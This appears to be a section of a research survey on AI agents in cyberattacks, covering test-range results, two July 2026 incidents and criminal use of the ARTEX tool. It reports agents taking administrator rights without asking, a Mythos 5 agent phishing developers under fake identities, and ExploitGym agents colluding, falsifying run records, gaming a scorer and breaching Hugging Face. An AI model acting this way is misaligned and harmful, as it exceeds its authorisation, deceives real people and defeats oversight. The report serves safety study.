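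In the same Scientific American article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, replies that agents from several developers repeatedly chose methods their operators hadn't authorised, even though the developers had strong financial reasons to prevent this. A more direct reply is that deployed agents also encounter access barriers. Irregular cites a coding agent that was blocked by a password requirement in February 2026 while trying to stop a web server, found another way to get full administrator rights and used it without asking. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) lists similar reports. In one, an agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, an agent assigned to create a demonstration account used stored credentials to give that account a paid subscription in the company's live database.

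These reports show that such behaviour also occurs outside artificial scenarios, but they are much less useful for judging whether the laboratory rates are realistic. Irregular's source for the February case is a user's Reddit post, and people are more likely to post about an agent that seized administrator rights than about one that stopped at a password prompt.

### When the agent suspects a test

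Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make these rates too high or too low. A common concern is that agents behave better when they think someone is checking. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, provides some evidence for this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of episodes where it didn't.

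If a model is suspicious in a share *w* of test runs, the test measures

*w* × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *w*) × (rate when not).

If the model is suspicious in a fifth of runs, *SayDo*'s two rates give an overall rate of 36%, only slightly below the unsuspicious rate of 39%. If it were suspicious in nine runs out of ten, the overall rate would be 25.5%, and the test would be seriously misleading. This assumes that suspicion caused the better behaviour, but the most blatantly dangerous tasks might have made the model both more suspicious and more careful.

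Anthropic has intervened more directly, by altering a model's internal activity to weaken its awareness that it is being tested. In the results collected in *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, misbehaviour rose from 8% to as much as 17.5% in Claude Opus 4.6, from 1.6% to 2.2% in Mythos Preview and from 2.5% to 3.2% in Opus 4.7. The tests covered misbehaviour in general, and for the first two models the increase was mostly in cooperation with harmful requests, so the results may not apply to unprompted hacking. Much of the awareness also remained. In one very unrealistic setting, signs of it in Opus 4.6 fell only from 98% to 62%.

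The bias can also run the other way, because an agent that believes nothing around it is real may attack more freely. Anthropic had wrongly told several Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where the attack would be wrong, but then rejected the idea, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. A Google DeepMind team concluded more generally in *Models may behave worse when eval aware* that the effect of spotting an artificial setting depends on what the model thinks the setting is for. In an example from *SayDo*, a model recognised the test and considered that the right answer might be to refuse, but it poured after deciding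 that the test "probably wants the pour done".

*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that an agent's belief that it was playing a game does not fully excuse attacks of this kind. A model that tends to conclude that its surroundings are fake, despite strong evidence that they are real, can carry that tendency into deployment, where the conclusion is always wrong. This argument seems right to the extent that the belief was unreasonable, which is hard to judge when the experimenters had told the model that it was in a simulation.

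Researchers can't easily correct for either bias, because they can't measure the awareness well. Counting the runs in which a model says it might be in a test gives only a lower bound, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes of its own very low count. Opus 4.6 never mentioned the possibility in one set of AISI tests, although Anthropic found internal signs of awareness in nearly every run of its unrealistic setting. More convincing servers and documents may not help much, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on whether the scenario looks realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable, since many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. The problem may also grow,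 as OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen as training for capabilities continued.

### What a rate means outside the scenario

How often an agent will break in at work depends on how often it meets situations that lead it to do so, as well as how often it breaks in when it meets them. Suppose an agent breaks in during 5% of runs of a scenario with a locked file, a stray administrator password and an urgent instruction. If that combination comes up in one task in 10,000, the scenario adds five break-ins per million tasks. A company that gives its agents a thousand tasks a day would wait more than six months for the first one, on average, while a provider whose agents handle ten million a day would see about 50 daily. If the combination comes up in one task in 100, the company would see a break-in about every two days and the provider about 5,000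 a day. These estimates leave out break-ins in situations that the experimenters didn't think of.

Claude Opus 5.5's rate of zero in Vaid's experiments is similarly limited. It is good evidence of how the model behaves when given faulty programming tests and an explicit rule against cheating, but weak evidence of what it would do if it came across a backup server and an unsecured password.

Differences in rates within a scenario are probably more useful to people who deploy agents than the rates themselves. If removing one sentence from the instructions cuts cheating from 44% to 6%, a company has reason to look for similar sentences in its own prompts, which takes little effort, even if its agents start from a much lower rate. It should still test the change on its own tasks. In its case study, AISI took a step towards that kind of check by collecting coding tasks from its staff's use of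 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare with its artificial scenarios.

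## Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents in two separate tests attacked real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Neither incident was a planned experiment, so there was no comparison group to show what caused the behaviour. But both involved real outsiders, whom planned experiments rightly avoid.

### An attack through a stranger's software

The smaller incident happened between 25 and 28 July, during an AISI test in which agents had open internet access and the misuse filters were off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI traces most of these actions to one sustained effort by a single agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

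That agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words related to its task and found a public project. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) excerpts, it apparently mistook the project for part of the task. It tried to get malicious code accepted there, emailed both maintainers under invented names, and planted instructions for any AI coding agent that might read the project's pages. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second fake account to defend it. It planned to wait a few minutes first so that the defence would look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated".

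The attack did no known harm, but the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where the suspicious member of the public had opened the code. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It discovered the activity on 28 July because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs and contacted GitHub and the people affected. The runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

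Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had an open connection and no filters. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why agents in the other 112 runs left outsiders alone or why one agent turned to deceiving people.

It is also unclear whether the agent knew that its victims were real, and AISI calls its evidence mixed. A smaller Anthropic model summarises Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reports that this smaller model at one point refused to continue, writing that it would not help with plans involving social engineering and taking over accounts.

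### The break-in at Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack and capture a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with the misuse filters off. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they could all fetch software from the same internal server. Agents discovered they could leave messages for each other on this server, and some found a way through it to the internet.

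The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on it with Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

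Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also broken into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Its security team first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the team used a Chinese open-weight model instead. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test only on 20 July, after a separate alert led its staff to find Hugging Face login details in the agents' files.

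### A check that didn't exist

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating. Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted correct ones without attacking anything. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected a second check to review the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They spent several days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

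The agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones, interfere with the scoring program and falsify the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, though all of these were small, obvious trials. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, because agents hoped to find information there about how the scoring program worked.

METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30%. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts differ less than this suggests, because the model also found some interest in the scorer in 97 agents and some interest in solutions or records in 89. METR had no time to check these classifications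 carefully, so the ranking of the motives is uncertain. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score.

Training probably made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for copying a hidden answer and for taking over a machine when the tools they were given couldn't do the job. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. In AISI's ranges, larger token budgets helped agents complete more of an attack, and may also give them more time to find a way out of the test.

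METR's investigation has limits. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to study records that were often millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. In one case, the model summarised a deceptive act without making the deception clear. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public details from the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

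### Warnings and a lawsuit

OpenAI had warnings before July, according to its own timeline. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on the shared server asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet, and around that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day.

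California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the claims.

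OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI's timeline supports at least part of California's argument. By the end of June, OpenAI could have predicted that agents with blocked tasks would try to get out through the shared server. It was much harder to predict that 700 of them would break into another company together, but OpenAI had good reason to stop the June run even without foreseeing that.

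### What planned experiments had missed

To study how cheating spreads, Vaid gave agents a shared record of each other's work, whereas OpenAI's agents created their own channel and organised large projects on it. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others developed rules for pausing or vetoing plans, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agreed to trials that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks even a single long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have achieved some of the results, although it warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

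Communication between agents also affects how researchers should interpret capability scores from ranges. If agents can share what they learn, as they also did in AISI's test, ten successes may be one discovery copied nine times. The usual estimates of a model's success rate then no longer apply.

Deception of real people was new as well. A range like The Last Ones has no employees or volunteers to manipulate, so it can't show whether an agent would try. The evidence from the two incidents is mixed. One of OpenAI's agents had found access to an email account and asked on the message board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, although it was probably taking part in the hacking. But when METR searched the records, it found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the attack, and none that tried.

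The Hugging Face agents also knew that they were going beyond their task. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test, and many wrote that it was out of scope. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of deliberate rule-breaking than the AISI incident, where the agent may have believed that the software project was part of the exercise.

In OpenAI's test, beating the scorer became the purpose of most of the agents' work on the message board. This harmed a real company, whereas experimenters usually treat cheating as something that spoils a capability score. Designers need to protect the scoring system as carefully as the flags and should also consider what agents believe about it, since a mistaken belief was enough to start this attack.

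### Counting accidents

Neither incident gives a useful estimate of how often agents do such things. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it ran. If there were at least 20,000, then the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. But most of them were already looking for a way to cheat, so this rate is weak evidence about agents in general.

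California's attorney general called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean the agents carried out 80 attacks. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The problem clearly affects more than one developer, but a list of known cases omits undetected incidents and runs in which nothing happened.

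AISI has started scanning about 40,000 past runs for similar behaviour, which should give a more informative count. If the scan found no cases and missed none, the rate in runs like those would probably be below one in 13,000. That figure would mostly describe older models and would not apply to ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products.

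### Isolation or realism

AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as real attackers do. This access makes failures much more harmful, because AISI can restore a virtual machine after a bad run but not a stranger's computer. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Isolating test agents protects outsiders but also prevents any behaviour that depends on them. An agent with no internet connection can't deceive a volunteer programmer or use a password leaked online. If it stays within the rules, researchers can't easily tell whether it respected them or had no opportunity to break them. Designers could build imitation websites with simulated people, but agents might recognise the fakes, and designers can only include targets they thought of. AISI probably would not have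 thought to include an unrelated software project that an agent might attack by mistake.

Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI thought it had cut its agents off from the internet, and Anthropic had told its models they were offline when they weren't. A leaky range may be more dangerous than an openly connected one if staff trust the barrier and watch the agents less closely.

AISI and OpenAI have since tightened isolation and monitoring. AISI no longer grants internet access by default, and staff must justify it for each test. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It is also building controls over what agents can reach, monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen, and checks that every task has a solution. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the shared server from the environment where its agents work, and expanded its automated monitoring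 of their reasoning. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after learning what to look for.

Isolating a test range may only modestly limit what researchers can learn about capability if the starting machine has good tools, since two models solved Zero Energy offline, although a connection might have made them faster. Isolation limits the study of propensity more, because a closely monitored range can safely record an agent's attempts to get out, but not what the agent would have done to the people and companies outside.

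## How range results compare with attacks on real networks

Authorised tests on working systems are the most comparable to range results, because the testers still know everything that their agents did. The ARTEMIS agents outperformed nine of ten human testers on a working university network, where they couldn't count on a deliberately built attack route. The human testers' results are also a better benchmark than AISI's estimates of how long an expert would need. But finding weaknesses is only an early part of an intrusion. Agents could find more weaknesses than most professionals do and still be worse at reaching a particular database or avoiding detection on the way.

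### AISI attacks its own cloud

AISI went further and had agents carry out whole attacks on its own systems. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise against a staging copy of its research platform, the kind organisations use to test changes. The copy ran on Amazon's cloud and held no real data, but its defences exactly matched those of the live platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal login details.

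One model found a route that nobody at AISI had known about. The route chained five steps and gave access to other users' work without those users having to click on anything. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This supports the Zero Energy result, since the agent again had to link several findings along a route nobody had planted, and extends it to cloud services, which Zero Energy left out.

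AISI compared several ways of using the models. When a model only read the source code, it produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers spent so much time sorting these reports that this became the most labour-intensive method. Agents that attacked the running copy gave more conclusive results, probably because an attack either works or doesn't.

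A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected traffic. The NCSC's view that such attacks are probably detectable therefore seems right for organisations with good monitoring but too optimistic for those without it. The exercise didn't measure whether staff could have acted on the alerts in time.

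### An espionage campaign and other early cases

Criminals and spies don't publish their methods, so evidence about them comes from victims, security companies and the attackers' own mistakes. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign against about 30 targets. It is widely considered the first reported case of espionage orchestrated by AI. According to teiss' *When AI becomes the attacker*, an AI agent did roughly 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people set the objectives and oversaw the results. Anthropic also reported that the agent sometimes invented login details, so its operators couldn't trust its output without checking it.

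The 80 to 90% figure measures the amount of work and is a poor guide to its importance. Choosing the right organisation, or recognising that a stolen document is valuable, may take a person only a few minutes but still determine whether the operation was worthwhile.

Similar errors appeared in a cloud intrusion that the security company Sysdig studied. The attacker found valid login keys in a public storage folder and gained administrator access in under ten minutes, using a language model to write code. The attacker also tried to enter accounts that didn't exist, some with numbers that counted up or down, as HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* recounts, but these errors barely slowed the intrusion.

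In July 2026, most criminals were still adding AI to their existing routines instead of handing whole attacks over to it, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). One exception was JadePuffer, an attack in which one person used agents to automate most of a ransomware operation, including the negotiation with the victim.

### ARTEX

That same month, a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free, open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack systems they own or have permission to test. ARTEX has no model of its own. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the user connects a language model and names a target and an objective, and ARTEX splits the job among specialised agents. Users can write rules about which systems are off limits, but CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, noted that the software does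 not enforce them by technical means. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had already found that agents in their ranges ignored such written limits.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August. On 7 October CrowdStrike described attacks that used it against South Korean financial institutions, and the next day the developer took down the public code, denied any involvement and ended public updates. By then other people had copies, and some adapted them into new tools, including a commercial version called ARTEX PRO and an offshoot called AntiFox, which attackers have used to search for cloud logins, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*.

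Nobody knows how many criminals use ARTEX. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 hosts with an openly reachable ARTEX control panel. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that about 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate installations. Some may belong to legitimate testers. On 155 of the hosts, Censys also found other tools that it classes as threats, but that class includes an ordinary scanner by ARTEX's developer. Many more installations are probably behind firewalls, where a scan can't find them.

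In a notice issued on 13 November, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once and is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Its traffic is noisy enough to set off alerts, but it moves so fast that defenders have little time to respond. The notice is a useful official judgement but not independent confirmation, because it summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, as Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale* points out.

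### The Korean banks and ConnectWise

In the Korean attacks, the intruder got in through a loan-inquiry service for brokers at one bank and an employee mobile system at another, the kind of secondary systems the FBI had in mind. The FBI says the personal information of about 67,000 people was stolen. The attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model but also ran Anthropic's Claude Code and xAI's Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). CrowdStrike thinks the motive was money and doesn't suspect state involvement.

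The ConnectWise attack, in October, went through a supplier that makes software for managing other companies' IT. ConnectWise's backup service had standing permission to enter customers' tenants, their separate areas of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group obtained the credentials that ConnectWise's applications used to identify themselves, which let it sign in to customers' tenants without any employee's password.

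Reports disagree about whether the attackers entered more than 2,250 tenants or only tried to. Infosecurity Magazine and Shivam report the FBI as saying that the compromise enabled access to that many. Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) instead quotes the FBI as describing "attempted authentication", and Microsoft's post, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), also describes attempts. Microsoft is the better source because it runs the service that handled the sign-ins, while the FBI was summarising others' reports, so the figure is the number of tenants the attackers tried to enter.

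The attackers entered a smaller number, which is still unknown. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins at more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. In one tenant, an application gave itself the highest administrator role. Microsoft says most of the group's targeting failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations. It adds that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean anyone took data.

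The most quoted figure for the attack's speed, 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, was the peak of a separate burst of password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations, which produced more than 151,000 failures and no successes. The sign-ins with stolen credentials were much slower, at a little over 200 in just under four minutes. Huntress observed that they went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked like a script working down a list. Microsoft says that AI agents made these sign-ins, and the agents may well have written or started such a script. But people have run scripts like that for decades, and it isn't clear how the attackers got the credentials. AI may therefore have contributed less to the ConnectWise breach than the headlines suggest.

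### What the attackers' own records show

The exposed databases that Check Point found came from ten ARTEX installations, and they offer the best view of how attackers direct these agents.

One operator used two ARTEX systems to attack ten unofficial signing services for about two weeks in October, seeking certificates for signing iPhone apps. The agents broke in, searched for certificate databases and tested what they found. They collected more than 300 certificates with passwords, three of which were usable. The attacks used about 36 billion tokens, which Check Point estimates cost $700 to $1,500, according to IT-Online.

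The criminals spent $70 to $150 per target, slightly less than the $168 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy. But they got about 3.6 billion tokens per target, roughly 50 times as many as that run used, and much of the effort was wasted.

In another campaign, the operator named 13 sites for trading accounts in Chinese mobile games. After about five days, the agents had more than 190,000 sets of login data, some of which the sites had stored in files anyone could download. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, which suggests around 6,000 working logins in total, as Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports.

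The campaign with the most targets earned nothing. Its operator asked the agents to steal cryptocurrency from 292 targets. Over four days they exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, including several serious weaknesses. Some agents also reported successful thefts because a server had replied "success", although the attacker's wallet was still empty. This failure probably wouldn't have appeared in a range, where an agent either submits the right flag or doesn't, so it never has to judge for itself whether it has achieved what its operator wanted.

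One agent in this campaign also attacked a supplier without being told to. While pursuing a particular wallet, it found exposed cloud credentials that let it change files on the storage a cryptocurrency service used to distribute its iPhone apps. It worked out that it could reach the service's users this way, changed a file and checked that the change had taken effect. The original file was later restored, and Check Point found no sign that the operator profited.

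Amazon reconstructed a more technically impressive case from an unprotected server. In September 2026, attackers gave agents called Cairn a list of university addresses in East Asia and told them to take control of the machines. In 11 minutes, the agents went from mapping a medical-imaging program to exploiting a flaw in it that nobody had publicly reported. The operator then gave them a connection into the university's network and directed them to more machines. The same campaign included about 16 hours of failed attempts on one database and more than 30,000 failed username and password combinations on another server, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*.

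### Comparing range and field

The table sets these cases against the range results from earlier sections.

| | Ranges | Attacks on real networks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | First flag after 22 minutes at the earliest on MHBench; median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy | Privileged access in under three hours in some cases; other campaigns ran for days or weeks |
| Noise | Thousands of alerts, even when researchers asked for stealth | Mass password guessing and noisy scanning; a basic alerting system missed AISI's agents |
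| Choice of target | The designers choose one network | Often a long list, from which agents take whatever is weak |
| Weak passwords and neglected systems | Designers plant them in some ranges and remove most of them in Zero Energy | Common ways in, along with missing login checks |
| Human direction | Usually a goal and nothing more | A goal, progress checks and sometimes new targets or connections |
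| Choice of model | Mostly the strongest available, often with safeguards off | Mostly cheap Chinese models with few refusals |

As in ranges, agents on real networks chain steps together, combining several modest weaknesses to gain serious access, and they keep going through failures that a human would find tedious. Range results were also a fair warning about speed, although the comparison is less exact than it looks. The "under three hours" figure covers only some of the successful intrusions and excludes the slow and failed ones. An attack can also include fast bursts but be slow overall. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* documents an intrusion in which another AI attack tool sent 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds, but the whole intrusion lasted 16 days.

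The field cases depended much more on carelessness than Zero Energy did. Many attacks linked to ARTEX exploited weak or known passwords and logins that required no second check, such as a code sent to a phone, according to UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*. The Cairn case shows that the agents could do harder things, but an attacker with hundreds of possible victims has little reason to spend two days on a well-defended one.

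The range results in earlier sections did not predict attackers' preference for cheap models. Evaluators want to know the most an agent can do, whereas criminals also care about cost and refusals. Suppose a cheap model breaks into 1% of targets at $1 per attempt, and an expensive one breaks into 40% at $168 per attempt. Each success costs $100 with the cheap model and $420 with the expensive one. The cheap model is therefore better for a thief who will rob anyone, but a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry is better off paying for the expensive one.

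The small model alias2-mini captured no flags on the MHBench networks, where an attacker couldn't leave and try an easier network. This indirect test could therefore misleadingly suggest that criminals would need a much stronger model.

Safeguards seem to have affected the choice of model too. On the ten exposed installations, Check Point saw refusals only from Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator continued the attack by switching to more permissive Chinese models. Price may also come to matter less. Amazon found that the attackers in the most prominent ARTEX campaign it observed stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI models and used them to run more attacks at the victims' expense.

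Planned ranges didn't cover attacks through suppliers either. Those in the earlier sections imitate one organisation or, in the healthcare exercise, two linked ones, and none includes a supplier whose stolen credentials give access to hundreds of customers' systems. The clearest warning came by accident in July, three months before the ConnectWise attack, when AISI's Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had asked it, or the ARTEX agent that changed the app files, to go through a supplier. This suggests that agents will find such routes wherever they exist, and that a range without suppliers can't show this behaviour.

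### Agents that imitate known hacking groups

Investigators try to identify who was behind an intrusion partly from the attacker's habits. They compare these with profiles in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups known to use them. If an agent can copy a group's habits on request, those habits are weaker evidence of who was responsible.

In June 2026, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic APTs*. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to act as one of five groups, three linked to Russian intelligence services, one to China and one to North Korea. Each version attacked two ranges, one imitating a company network and the other a military one, once against each of two AI defenders, for a total of 20 runs. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and each run lasted about six hours.

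The group the attacker imitated made no visible difference to the outcome. All ten attacks on the company's network succeeded, capturing two to 12 hosts, and all ten on the military network failed or stalled. The network therefore mattered far more than the imitated group or the defender's model, but with only two networks it's hard to tell which of their features mattered.

To measure the imitation, the researchers calculated

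precision = techniques used that appear in the group's profile / all techniques used.

Precision was between 55 and 80% in the ten successful attacks. The paper concludes that an investigator could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that identifying attackers by their techniques is breaking down as a method.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers wrote each agent's instructions from the same ATT&CK pages they used to score it, so the test partly measures whether a model follows instructions. The profiles are also long, with at least 30 to 50 relevant techniques each, and many groups use the same common ones. If an agent posing as group A uses 20 techniques, of which 14 appear in A's profile and 13 in group B's, its precision is 70% for A and 65% for B. An investigator would have almost no reason to prefer A. A more useful measure is how much better an agent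 matches its assigned group than the other four.

In eight of the ten attacks on the company, the agents also took over the defender's own tool for managing computers and used it to send their commands, a habit that belonged to none of the groups. If different attackers use the same model, shared habits like this may make the groups harder to tell apart but make it easier to recognise that an AI agent was involved. ATT&CK is little help so far in recognising this involvement. Anthropic found that all 13,873 malicious actions in its own study fitted ATT&CK's categories, but that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent directing an attack by itself.

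In real cases, investigators have relied on clues other than technique. Amazon linked the ARTEX campaigns to Chinese groups with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, time-zone settings, choice of targets and tools. An agent told to copy a group's techniques wouldn't automatically fake all of these. But most of these clues came from the attackers' own exposed records, and an investigator with only the victim's logs would depend more on technique.

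### Decoys that catch AI attackers

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system that exists only to be attacked. It has no legitimate users, so nearly everyone who connects to it is an intruder or a scanner. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs tens of thousands of honeypots in a network called MadPot, which records nearly two billion hostile interactions a day.

One decoy posed as a server that gives AI agents access to tools, including a tool that handed out fake cloud credentials. An attacker requested the list of tools and used the credentials tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. It tested the credentials within ten seconds. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error and tried five ways of getting the fake data out, switching methods when one failed.

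AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent, for reasons reported in Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made typing errors. A fixed script could have matched the attacker's pace, but it couldn't have used tools it wasn't written for. The attacker also paused for 30 to 68 seconds when it changed strategy, which would fit a language model planning during each pause and ordinary software then running a batch of commands.

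The evidence from the decoys supports the range results on adaptation, since this attacker tried new methods when earlier ones failed. It also suggests that at least some agents don't check for traps. This one took the bait within a second, whereas Trident had learned to abandon hosts that might be decoys.

MadPot also measured attacks on AI systems, but these results are not evidence about AI attackers, because people or ordinary scripts may have launched most of the attacks. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median time before a new decoy received its first attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

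MadPot's most useful evidence about ARTEX came by luck. Between 3 October and 5 November, agents sent requests containing their working notes to decoys that imitated popular services for using language models. Amazon could read the agents' lists of targets and how their operators had told them to grade stolen credentials. As Cybernews notes, a target's name in those notes doesn't prove that the agents broke in.

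### The attackers nobody catches

Almost all of this field evidence exists because attackers made mistakes or were conspicuous. Check Point's ten databases came from careless operators, who were well under 1% of the owners of the 1,608 live ARTEX installations it found. The Korean attacker CrowdStrike described left folders of prompts and session histories open to the internet. The Cairn operators forgot to protect a server, and the other attackers Amazon observed had attacked decoys.

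Suppose there are *n* noisy attackers and *s* stealthy ones, and investigators catch a share *p* of the noisy ones and *q* of the stealthy ones. The share of noisy attackers among those caught is

*np* / (*np* + *sq*).

If there are 100 noisy AI attackers and 100 stealthy ones, and investigators catch half of the noisy ones but only 2% of the stealthy ones, their reports will cover 50 noisy attackers and two stealthy ones. A reader of those reports would conclude that 96% of AI attackers are noisy, when the true figure is 50%.

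The same bias affects other entries in the table. Operators who leave their databases open may also choose the cheapest model, supervise it least and go after easy victims. A careful intelligence service might use a stronger model on its own machines, direct it closely and attack only a few targets. The field evidence can therefore reliably show that something happens, such as an agent exploiting an unknown flaw, but it is a poor guide to how common that is.

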